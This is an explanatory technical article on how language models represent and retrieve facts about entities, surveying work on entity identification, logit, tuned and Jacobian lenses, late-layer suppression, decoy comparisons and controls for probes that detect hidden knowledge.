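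### How compact information about the subject is

Language models represent which subject a text is about, and a few directions in their hidden states are enough to identify that subject. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, using five open models, from GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, and about 160,000 sentences that mention people, places and organisations. They had each model read every sentence twice and took the hidden state at the last token of the mention in the second reading, so that it could reflect the whole sentence.

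They then measured whether mentions of the same entity lay close together and far from mentions of other entities. In Llama-2-7B, the score was 0.90 out of 1 after they reduced the states to 20 dimensions, 3% below the score with all 4,096. Separation was best in layers 6 to 8 out of 32. The country Georgia and the US state of Georgia were mixed at the start, because the input token is the same, but had separated by layer 8. Separation worsened in later layers, perhaps because those layers prepare the next word.

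The study measured how well entities can be told apart, not how much of the variance they account for, so it doesn't show that identity information dominates the hidden state. Sakata and colleagues chose the 20 dimensions by linear discriminant analysis, which extends the two-group discriminant to many groups and looks for directions in which entities differ clearly relative to the variation among mentions of the same entity. In the two-axis example, the same method would pick out an axis that holds 1% of the variance. The researchers also drew their random comparison vectors directly in 20 dimensions instead of reducing them in the same way, so that comparison doesn't show how much separation the method itself can create.

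Separating entities may also help the model answer. Llama-2-7B answered questions, such as where an organisation has its headquarters, in prompts that used different names for the same organisation. It gave its most common answer 71% of the time for 20 organisations whose names vary little, and 39% of the time for 20 whose names vary a lot. Sakata and colleagues attribute the difference to confusion between entities, though the more varied names may also include rare ones that the model knows less about. Either way, the model needs information about Ferrand's identity before it can retrieve the birthplace.

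### Whether one fact can be separated from the others

Even if the model identifies Ferrand correctly, it may represent her birthplace along directions that also encode other facts about her. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well interpretability methods can isolate one attribute of an entity in Llama-2-7B. Its dataset includes 3,552 cities, with attributes such as country, language and continent, and 928 Nobel laureates, with attributes such as field and country of birth.

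Each method had to find the part of the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name that holds a given attribute. Huang and colleagues then replaced that part with the corresponding part from another entity. If they moved the continent from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the target attribute changed as intended and how often the other attributes stayed the same.

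Replacing the entire hidden state scored about 40%, because it also changes the other attributes. Principal component analysis did no better. The best method trained a subspace to change the target and leave everything else alone. It scored 60% on entities it had not seen in training and 66% on new prompts.

Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. With all five supervised methods, changing a city's country tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude also affected each other, but language and continent could be separated. For the country attribute, the best method became better at leaving other attributes unchanged between layers 8 and 16, so facts that overlap in early layers may be easier to separate in later ones.

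If the same holds for people, Ferrand's nationality and birthplace might overlap, so that information about her being French also supports "Paris". But a low score may reflect the limits of the methods as well as real overlap in the model. The study also tested only one model at one token position, mostly with questions the model answered correctly. It shows that attributes of the same entity interfere when researchers edit them, but not that they interfere when the model answers a question.

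### Recognising a subject without identifying it

A model can also represent whether it has learned much about the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions for this in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection.

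Some directions became active for familiar names and others for unfamiliar ones, across basketball players, films, cities and songs. One "unknown" direction was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and for "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist. The directions that worked best across all four types were in the middle layers. The same direction responds to a player and a film, so it doesn't identify the entity.

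Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unfamiliar entities. When they added the "unknown" direction to the hidden states, the model refused almost every question. It also refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. This was a very large change, since the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state itself. However, editing the weights so that no layer could write along this direction greatly reduced refusals, so the direction also matters in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

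The "unknown" direction also made later heads attend less to the entity's name. These heads move facts to the last position, so a model could in principle have stored Ferrand's birthplace but fail to extract it because her name activated the "unknown" direction. Then "Lyon" would get little support in the final state, even though a probe might find it in the state at her name.

The study can't show how often that happens. It labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. An entity whose facts the model had stored but couldn't recall would therefore count as unknown.

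### What later layers do to the subject

A hidden state with strong identity information in the middle of the network can still lead to the right answer, because later layers can remove some of that information. In the two-axis example, suppose a later layer reduced the standard deviation of the identity variation from 5 to 0.5. The fixed reader with weights of 0.9 and 0.436 would then be right about 94% of the time instead of 58%.

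In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) observed something similar in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which both have 32 layers. They asked the models to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept only the lists that were entirely correct. At the last position before each answer, they multiplied the output of every attention layer and MLP by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' logits each output raised or lowered.

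In the middle layers, attention to the subject raised the logit of the first token of the subject's name more than that of any answer's first token. For a question about cities in China, it would raise "China" more than "Beijing" or "Shanghai". MLPs from the middle layers onwards raised all three answers much more than attention did. From about layer 28, attention lowered the subject's logit, and the late MLPs lowered it as well, especially before the second and third answers.

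This directly measures the subject outweighing the answer, but only in what attention adds in the middle layers. Yan and Jia used the logit lens, which they note is less reliable in early layers, and they tracked only the subject's name, not everything the model represents about the subject. Lowering the logit for "China" keeps the model from repeating the subject as its answer, but it doesn't necessarily remove information about China that favours one city over another.

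Several separate findings suggest that when a model answers wrongly, identity information outweighs the correct token in the final state, but this is still an inference. Subject heads can retrieve facts the question didn't ask for, and some attributes of an entity are hard to separate. However, Yan and Jia studied only correct lists, and Sakata and colleagues measured whether identity can be read but did not test whether it changes the answer.

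A direct test would compare people born in Lyon whose birthplace the model gets right with those whose birthplace it gets wrong. If identity information causes the errors, the logit for "Lyon" should be about the same in both groups, while the competitor's logit should be higher in the group the model gets wrong. That increase should come from attention heads that read the person's name, and it should shrink when we replace the part of the name's state that favors the competitor with its average over other people. If the logit for "Lyon" is instead lower in the group the model gets wrong, the model has retrieved the answer too weakly or lost it before the final layer.

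## Reading the answer at intermediate layers

If "Lyon" has less support than usual in the final hidden state, the model may have retrieved Ferrand's birthplace only weakly, or it may have retrieved it well and then lost it in later layers. We can't tell which from the final state, because it is the sum of everything the layers added. We might be able to tell from the states after earlier layers, if we have a way to find "Lyon" in them.

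### The logit lens and what it misses

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. To use it on the Ferrand question, we save the hidden state at the last position after every layer, then apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to each one. We then compare the logits of "Lyon" and "Paris" across layers. At the last layer, the logits should match the model's output.

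Anything that layer 20 writes along the row for "Lyon" shows up immediately in the logit lens. But layer 20 may write the birthplace along a different direction. Suppose that for people born in Lyon, it adds 10 units along a direction $q$ perpendicular to that row. The logit lens then shows no extra support for the token. If an MLP at layer 28 responds to $q$ by adding 12 units along the row, "Lyon" jumps up the ranking, although the birthplace had been in the state for eight layers.

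*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the middle layers don't have to use the unembedding matrix's directions, because later layers can still rotate, amplify and mix what a state contains. Only the last few layers have to line up with the matrix. The paper also cites 2023 tests by Belrose and colleagues, in which the logit lens favoured certain tokens, was unreliable in early layers and failed entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

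The answer can also appear as a different token. In the translation prompts of Wendler and colleagues, the logit lens gave higher probability to English words in the middle layers even though the correct answer was in Chinese, so anyone tracking only the Chinese token would have missed the concept in those layers.

### Lenses fitted to the model's output

Newer lenses transform the state before the final readout. They all have the form

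$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, and $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are a matrix and a vector for that layer. The lenses differ in where these come from:

| Lens | Matrix | Added vector | Source of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Identity | None | No fitting |
| Tuned | Trained | Trained | Matching the model's final output probabilities |
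| Representation | Trained | Trained | The same as the tuned lens |
| Jacobian | Average of derivatives | None | Measuring how small changes to the state affect final states |

Belrose and colleagues introduced the *tuned lens*. For each layer, they trained the matrix and vector to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, measured by KL divergence. This training doesn't use the true birthplace. If the model answers "Paris", the training target for that prompt is mostly "Paris", so a lens that matched its targets perfectly would show "Paris" at every layer, even if some middle layer strongly supported the correct answer, "Lyon".

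This also affects correct answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of its depth. On one question, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only meaningless word fragments below layer 58. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens infers what kind of token is coming and then reports the most likely token of that kind.

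In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. The tuned lens therefore differed from the logit lens there almost entirely in its added vector, which is the same for every prompt. Any advantage it had in predicting the model's output at those layers came from this fixed correction rather than from reading more out of the particular state.

The *representation lens* uses the same training. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) describes training these lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 226 million tokens of text. The researchers wanted to find which parts of the state contain information about the next token, and how this changes with depth.

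After the first layer, the lens's top token matched the model's final token about 20% of the time according to the paper's introduction, and 28–33% according to its detailed results. The rate rose to about 56% in the middle layers. The logit lens's top token matched about 1% of the time in the early layers, 3–10% in the middle and 30–50% near the end. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the final token is among the leading candidates from the start, but in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

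A fixed added vector can't explain a rate of 20% or more, because even the most common token makes up only a few per cent of ordinary text. But how often one token follows another might explain much of it, because after one layer the state still mostly reflects the current token, and a trained matrix can learn to predict "States" from "United". A fair comparison would be a table of the most likely next token after each token. The test also covered every position in ordinary text rather than factual questions, so the rates don't show that a model retrieves someone's birthplace in its first layer.

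Lombardo and colleagues also cite their earlier work on a low-rank lens, which matched the full lens using only about 3–6% of the state's dimensions, or roughly 120 to 250 in a model with 4,096. Elsewhere in the paper, the range is 3–10%. However, the lens's matrix is the identity plus a correction, and only the correction is low-rank. The identity still passes every dimension of the state to the readout. The result therefore shows that a few dimensions need correcting, which is weaker than showing that the prediction occupies only those dimensions.

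### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues developed the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to measure what a state tends to make the model say. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each entry of a final state changes when someone slightly changes each entry of an earlier one. The lens uses the average

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

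over positions $t$, the same or later positions $t'$, and 1,000 pieces of text with 128 tokens each. In the earlier example, suppose that adding one unit along $q$ at layer 20 adds 1.2 units along the row for "Lyon" in the final state, on average. The J-lens then turns the 10 units along $q$ into 12 units of support for "Lyon", eight layers before the logit lens could show any.

If later layers convert $q$ into "Lyon" only when the question is about a birthplace, averaging over general text nearly erases the effect. The average also includes later positions, so a high score for "Lyon" may mean only that the model is likely to mention the city at some point. This makes the J-lens a poor predictor of the next token. Through most of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its probabilities were further from the model's output than those of the plain logit lens.

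The J-lens does much better at showing intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts on which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted a concept as found if it was among a lens's top tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, though only slightly better than the logit lens on two of them, and the tuned lens did worst.

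Researchers also tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. At each layer, each token has its own *J-lens vector*, the direction that raises that token's score. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-lens. Swapping the state's components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps put the matching new answer first 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

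These are production models with private weights, which outsiders can test only through prompts, so studies of their internals are rare. Gurnee and colleagues also released code for open models. Fitting the lens takes one forward pass per text and one backward pass per dimension of the state. Once it is fitted, each reading needs only one matrix multiplication.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It groups similar states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster, and combines the eight averages using weights fitted to reveal intermediate steps on questions the model answers correctly. This makes the readings clearer, but it doesn't show how well the lens works on questions the model gets wrong.

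### Information outside the J-space

At any one position, only a few J-lens vectors are strongly active, typically around 25 in the layers where the lens works well. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as all the points we can build by adding at most $k$ J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. They usually set $k$ to 25 or less.

The J-space is the set of states that can be written as a weighted sum of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with no negative weights, so it isn't a linear subspace. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and they usually span the entire space, so without those two restrictions every state would belong to the J-space. For example, with three J-lens vectors in a plane and $k=1$, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. Adding a step along one ray to a step along another gives a point between them, outside the J-space, but a subspace would have to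 contain that point.

To measure how much of a concept lies in the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to talk about a concept, took the hidden state just before its reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They then approximated this vector with 16 J-lens vectors. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

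When the model had to name something, its answer depended mostly on the small J-space part of the concept vector. In one experiment, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and the researchers tried to replace it with another by swapping parts of the two items' concept vectors. Swapping only the J-space parts put the new item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining parts, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

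The 6–7% implies that much of what a state contains about Lyon might never appear in a list of top tokens. It is not comparable to the 3.5% share of energy for "Lyon" in the final state, because the 3.5% concerns a single token row and includes the average state.

Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue a text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but the J-lens showed no numbers. When they asked the model for the length of a line, the lens showed numbers, and swapping them changed the answer.

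Conversely, a token can appear in the J-lens without affecting the output in a given task. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

To see which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all of its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU and on SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when they removed the vectors over the widest range of layers.

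The paper lists factual recall among the abilities that survive, but MMLU and SQuAD both include the answer in the prompt. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, Sonnet 4.5's score fell well below that of the unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models can often recognise a fact they fail to produce.

The removal also left in place the J-lens vectors for the unmodified model's ten most likely output tokens. On the Ferrand question, it would have kept the vectors for both "Lyon" and "Paris". The experiment therefore tests whether a model needs other concepts to reach its answer, not whether it can answer without the J-lens vector for the answer itself.

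### Right answers that rise and fall

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024), Jiang, Qi and colleagues used lenses to examine whether models retrieve the right answer before giving a wrong one. They looked for facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right with one wording and wrong with another. For instance, the model correctly completed a sentence about Isaac Barrow's field of expertise with "mathematics", but when asked for his professional field, it answered that this was unclear.

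They applied the logit lens at the last position of each prompt and counted how often a token ranked first or in the top five before the output layer:

| Token | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, when the model answered correctly | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Right answer, when the model answered wrongly | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| First token of the wrong reply | 68.0% | 92.7% |

These figures appear to come from the best single layer for each kind of fact, averaged over the kinds. The share of questions on which the answer token ranked first at any layer could be higher. For example, if the token ranked first only at layer 20 for three questions out of ten and only at layer 25 for two others, the best single layer would give 30%, but the token would have ranked first at some layer on 50% of the questions.

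Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors happen because the model doesn't retrieve the fact in its middle layers, which is consistent with the answer being absent or weak. In fewer cases, the right answer rose about as high as it did under the successful wording and then fell again, which is consistent with later layers having weakened it or raised other tokens above it.

The comparison is inexact because a reply counted as correct if the answer appeared within its first ten tokens, while the lens showed only the first token. When the model is about to say that Barrow's field is unclear, there is little reason to expect "mathematics" to rank first at that position. Only about half of the roughly 200 classified errors named a wrong entity, and the rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies.

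Using the tuned lens, Jiang and colleagues found that the right answer usually appeared around layer 20 of 32, while the first token of a wrong reply appeared earlier. In the Barrow example, the wrong token was visible from the first layer. They interpret this as an early guess that persists through later layers. But a lens trained to predict the model's final output can assign a high probability to a common opening word long before the model's own computation has determined that output.

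Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt described a different way for later layers to override a correct prediction in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave models example questions with wrong labels and decoded a prediction at each layer. In early layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong labels, but past a certain layer it fell when the labels were wrong. They linked part of this drop to late attention heads that copy the false labels. The prompt supplied the wrong answer in that experiment, whereas the question about Ferrand doesn't mention Paris.

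### Do late layers suppress the answer?

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that late layers actively suppress correct answers. They asked Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with two to nine billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts balanced between the answers 1, 2 and 3. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1".

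Probes nevertheless recovered the count from the state at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Some of the information therefore seems to get lost on the way to that position, before any late layer could suppress it there.

To measure suppression, Datta and colleagues took about 100 wrong answers and applied the logit lens before and after each late component. Each time, they calculated the gap in probability between the model's answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points and the other two components added almost nothing.

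This gap can widen without any suppression. Suppose the lens gives "1" a probability of 2% and the right answer, "2", a probability of 1.2%, because unrelated tokens still hold most of the probability. If the last layers make those tokens less likely, the two might end up at 50% and 30%. The gap has grown from 0.8 to 20 percentage points, but the right answer is 25 times as probable as before, and the difference between the two logits hasn't changed. The gap must also end up positive, because Datta and colleagues included only wrong answers.

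Their activation-patching experiment avoids this problem by using logits. They ran the model on a prompt with a changed word or letter, then replaced one component's output with its output from the original prompt. For one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B, this shifted the logits away from the original right answer by 10–15% of the difference between the two prompts. This is better evidence of a component working against the right answer. However, the model already favoured the right count on every original prompt they used, so the head has this effect even when the model is not making an error.

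Counting letters also differs from recalling a birthplace, because the model computes the count from a word in the prompt but has to retrieve Ferrand's birthplace from its weights. A tendency to always answer "1" may have little in common with a preference for "Paris" over "Lyon".

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, used 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with one right and one wrong single-token answer. Marín appended each answer to its question, rather than having the model generate one, and applied the logit lens at the position of the appended token. At every layer, Marín compared the probabilities of the right and wrong tokens, ignoring all other tokens.

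In Llama-2 13B, the lens gave the right token 77% of the two tokens' combined probability at the last layer when the right token was appended. When the wrong token was appended, the right token's share fell as low as 8%. Of the other five models with usable results, three had minimums between 8% and 13%, and the two smallest models had minimums of 25% and 32%.

These numbers show that the lens favours whichever token the model has just read, despite the paper's title. The state at "Paris" contains information about "Paris" because "Paris" is the input at that position, and the state helps predict what comes after the city's name. Marín acknowledges in the July 2026 revision that the model may simply be conforming to the token, and proposes appending an unrelated token as a control.

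The 77% and 8% figures also come from different layers. The 77% is from the last layer, while the 8% is from whichever layer gave the lowest average. Picking the most extreme of dozens of layers makes the wrong token's effect look larger than it would at a layer fixed in advance. When Marín replaced the states at single layers in Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B with those from the run with the right answer, no layer consistently restored the right token.

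### Comparing the answer with decoys

The same bias affects any search for "Lyon" across many layers. Suppose a model has stored nothing about Ferrand, and each middle layer ranks one of four French cities first, with "Lyon" leading 25% of the time. If the layers amount to five independent draws, "Lyon" leads at least once with probability $1-0.75^5$, or 76%. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the number of independent draws is much smaller than the number of layers, but it is still more than one.

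A rising rank can also mislead. Chughtai and colleagues found that some components raise the scores of many possible answers at once. If every French city climbs from around 10,000th place to the top 50, the rise of "Lyon" shows only that the model has processed the question as asking for a French city.

Decoys address both problems. A decoy is a wrong answer of the same type, for example another French city about as common as Lyon, with a name that is also a single token. A test for a set of people could go like this:

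1. Choose the lens, the accepted forms of each name and 19 decoys per person before looking at any rankings. Leave out the competitor, because we already know that it won.
2. Use a separate set of questions to choose one layer, then keep that layer fixed.
3. At that layer, check how often the right answer scores above all its decoys.
4. If the test uses each answer's best layer instead, give every decoy its own best layer too.

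If the states contain no information about birthplace and the decoys are well matched, the right answer should come first among the 20 names about 5% of the time, or about 10 times over 200 people. If it came first 60 times, that would be strong evidence that the states contain some information about where these people were born.

Matching on frequency won't remove every difference between cities, so it helps to use the birthplaces of other people in the set as decoys. Each city is then the right answer for some people and a decoy for others, and we can test whether "Lyon" scores higher for people born there than for people with similar names born elsewhere.

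Decoys also help explain why a right answer falls behind. Suppose the logit lens gives these logits for the Ferrand question:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 26 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Average decoy | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Paris | 8 | 13 | 18.75 |

"Lyon" leads at layer 20 but is then outscored by "Paris", because later layers add more support for "Paris" than for "Lyon". This isn't suppression, since the logit for "Lyon" keeps rising and stays 4 points above the average decoy throughout. If the average decoy had instead reached 18 at the last layer, the later layers would have erased whatever set "Lyon" apart from other cities.

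Even a shrinking lead over the decoys doesn't prove active suppression. Later layers might have raised every other city without strengthening "Lyon", or moved the birthplace to directions that the lens can't read. To call a component suppressive, we would want its output to lower the logit for "Lyon" more than the decoys' logits, and "Lyon" to recover when we remove that output.

A failed decoy test doesn't show the birthplace is missing either. The lenses have one direction per token, so they can miss a fact the model represents in another form, such as a region or a group of related cities. Detecting such a representation takes a probe trained on birthplaces.

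## Training a probe to find the answer, and testing the probe

A probe trained on birthplaces learns its own directions from hidden states labelled with the right cities, so it can find "Lyon" in a form that no lens shows. It can detect a regional clue, or an answer that accounts for only 1% of the variance. But it will also use anything else that correlates with the right city, such as a Breton surname, so a high score on its own isn't evidence that the model recalled anything.

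### Building a probe for birthplaces

A probe can either name the answer or judge a candidate:

| | Naming probe | Judging probe |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the state at | The last token of "Odile Ferrand was born in the city of" | "Lyon", after the same words |
| Outputs | One city from a fixed list | The probability that the candidate is right |
| Learns from | Several people born in each city | Right and wrong candidates for each person |
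| Success suggests | The city was decodable before any answer appeared | The state differs between right and wrong answers once the model has read them |

A naming probe gives more direct evidence about why "Lyon" ranks low, but it needs more data. For 100 cities and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe has about 410,000 weights. Training on 2,000 people provides only 20 examples per city, so the probe may fail even if the information is there. A judging probe needs only one direction and can score cities that were not in its training data.

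Researchers usually train a probe for each layer and keep the best, which inflates the score just as it does with lenses. If 30 independent probes picked at random between two cities for each of 100 people, the best would score about 60% on average. The bias disappears if we train on one group of people, choose the layer on a second and report the score on a third.

All questions about one person must stay in the same group. Otherwise the probe could learn Ferrand's birthplace from one wording in training and then be tested on another wording of the same question. Questions about marriages can leak answers in a less obvious way, because learning that A married B also reveals whom B married. Gekhman and colleagues therefore made sure that nobody in the training questions about marriages was the answer to a test question.

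### What a probe can learn instead of the fact

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to detect memorisation by a probe. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. The model couldn't have learned these labels in training, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

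The method relies on the same words appearing in training and testing. If we give everyone a random birthplace and split the data by person, nothing the probe memorises about the training group helps it predict Ferrand's birthplace, and its accuracy should fall to chance. The split already stops memorisation from raising the test score, but random labels are still useful for checking the whole procedure. If we shuffle the birthplaces, repeat every step and still score clearly above chance, information about the test answers has leaked into the procedure.

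*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels create an unnatural task, which a probe that only memorises solves best. A probe that does badly on this task can still rely on some other shortcut in the real one. A better control is designed around the shortcut we suspect.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into a direct answer will make that answer correct. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by only telling early from late. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes' AUC was on average 0.28 higher than the control probes'. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random state that worked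 above a random one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

One likely shortcut for a judging probe is to detect how difficult the question is. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that only separates easy questions from hard ones would have an AUC of 0.90, because most right answers belong to easy questions and most wrong answers to hard ones. But it would give "Lyon" and "Paris" the same score as answers to the same question.

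The wording of a question can also reveal how difficult it is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that if a benchmark combines easy questions with questions about events after the model's training ended, a probe can predict errors from the mention of 2025. The study added obscure questions about earlier events, which the model also got wrong. It also compared its probes with a classifier that was given only features of the prompt, such as its year, topic, length and keywords.

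Each control for the birthplace probe removes a different explanation:

| Control | What it rules out | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|
| Split by person | Memorised birthplaces | Names or professions that hint at a city |
| Shuffled labels, all steps repeated | Leaks and a lucky choice of layer | Any real correlation with birthplace |
| Classifier that sees only the text | Hints in the name, wording or candidate that it can detect | Subtler hints that take a language model to detect |
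| Same probe on an untrained model | Success from the input tokens and the network's design alone | Anything the model learned, including stereotypes about names |
| Comparison within one question | Reading the question's difficulty | A preference for certain candidates |
| Decoys that are right for other people | A general preference for common or well-formed names | An association between this person and the city that isn't her birthplace |

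### Scoring answers from inside and outside

Gekhman and colleagues used a judging probe in *Inside-Out* and avoided the difficulty problem by comparing answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method $S$. For a question $q$, it is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

$$K_q=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a_{\text{right}})>S(q,a_{\text{wrong}})}{\text{number of right–wrong pairs}}$$

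Random scores give a value of about 0.5, and a value of 1 means perfect knowledge. The full definition averages over different wordings of the question, but the study used one wording to save computation.

An *external* score can use only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* score can also use its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score ranks answers clearly better than every external one. They tried three external scores. The first was the probability of generating the whole answer, and the second adjusted this for length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct and used the probability of a yes. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's hidden state after the question and answer.

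The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers left out birthplaces because the right answer could be a city or a country, which makes grading harder.

The probe's training set contained 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, the greedy answer was the example of a right answer, and the example of a wrong one came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common. The set was limited to these questions because a probe trained on all the model's answers might learn to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones instead of right answers from wrong ones.

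The probe beat all three external scores for each of the three models on all four kinds of question. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best of them. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. P(True) was always the best external score, and for Llama it was far ahead of the other two. So asking Llama to check an answer revealed much of the knowledge that its generation probabilities didn't show.

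One example from Gemma asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
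| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Generation probability ranks three of the pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. But the probe gives both right answers a probability below 50%, so it would reject them if it judged each one separately. A rule that prefers candidates sharing a word with the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly. One example is weak evidence about the other questions, but it shows why the probe should be compared with a text-only classifier as well as with the model's output probabilities.

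The probe could also have learned to recognise answers that the model was likely to give rather than correct ones, because the correct examples in its training data were all greedy answers. However, this can't explain its results on 7.2% of all questions, where it ranked the answers perfectly even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the true answer had a generation probability below 1%.

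Random ranking is also unlikely to explain most of these cases. For questions about spouses, the study's counts imply an average of more than 200 different candidates per question, so random scores would rarely put the true answer first. But the true answer came from a database, while the model generated the other candidates, perhaps including invented names and odd spellings. The correct training examples also had to match the database's answers, so the probe may have learned to give higher scores to names written in the database's form. We could test this by adding another question's true answer as a decoy and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

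Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, and it reached 32.0% when they added the true answer wherever the model hadn't sampled it. Without those added answers, Gemma gained only one percentage point, even though it had the largest relative gap between internal and external scores. A large gap therefore doesn't guarantee many more correct answers, because the model still has to sample a correct answer and the probe has to rank it first.

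### Reading correctness from the answer's tokens

An earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024; ICLR 2025), examined where in a reply a probe can best detect an error. The researchers had two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B write free-form answers on ten datasets. In each reply, they located the *exact answer tokens*, the ones that would affect whether the answer is correct if changed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

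The AUCs below are for the trivia questions in TriviaQA and the instruction-tuned models:

| Where the detector gets its score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Reading the state at the answer rather than at the end of the reply raised the AUC by 0.14 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama. For Llama, the probe outperformed the model's own output scores by only 0.04.

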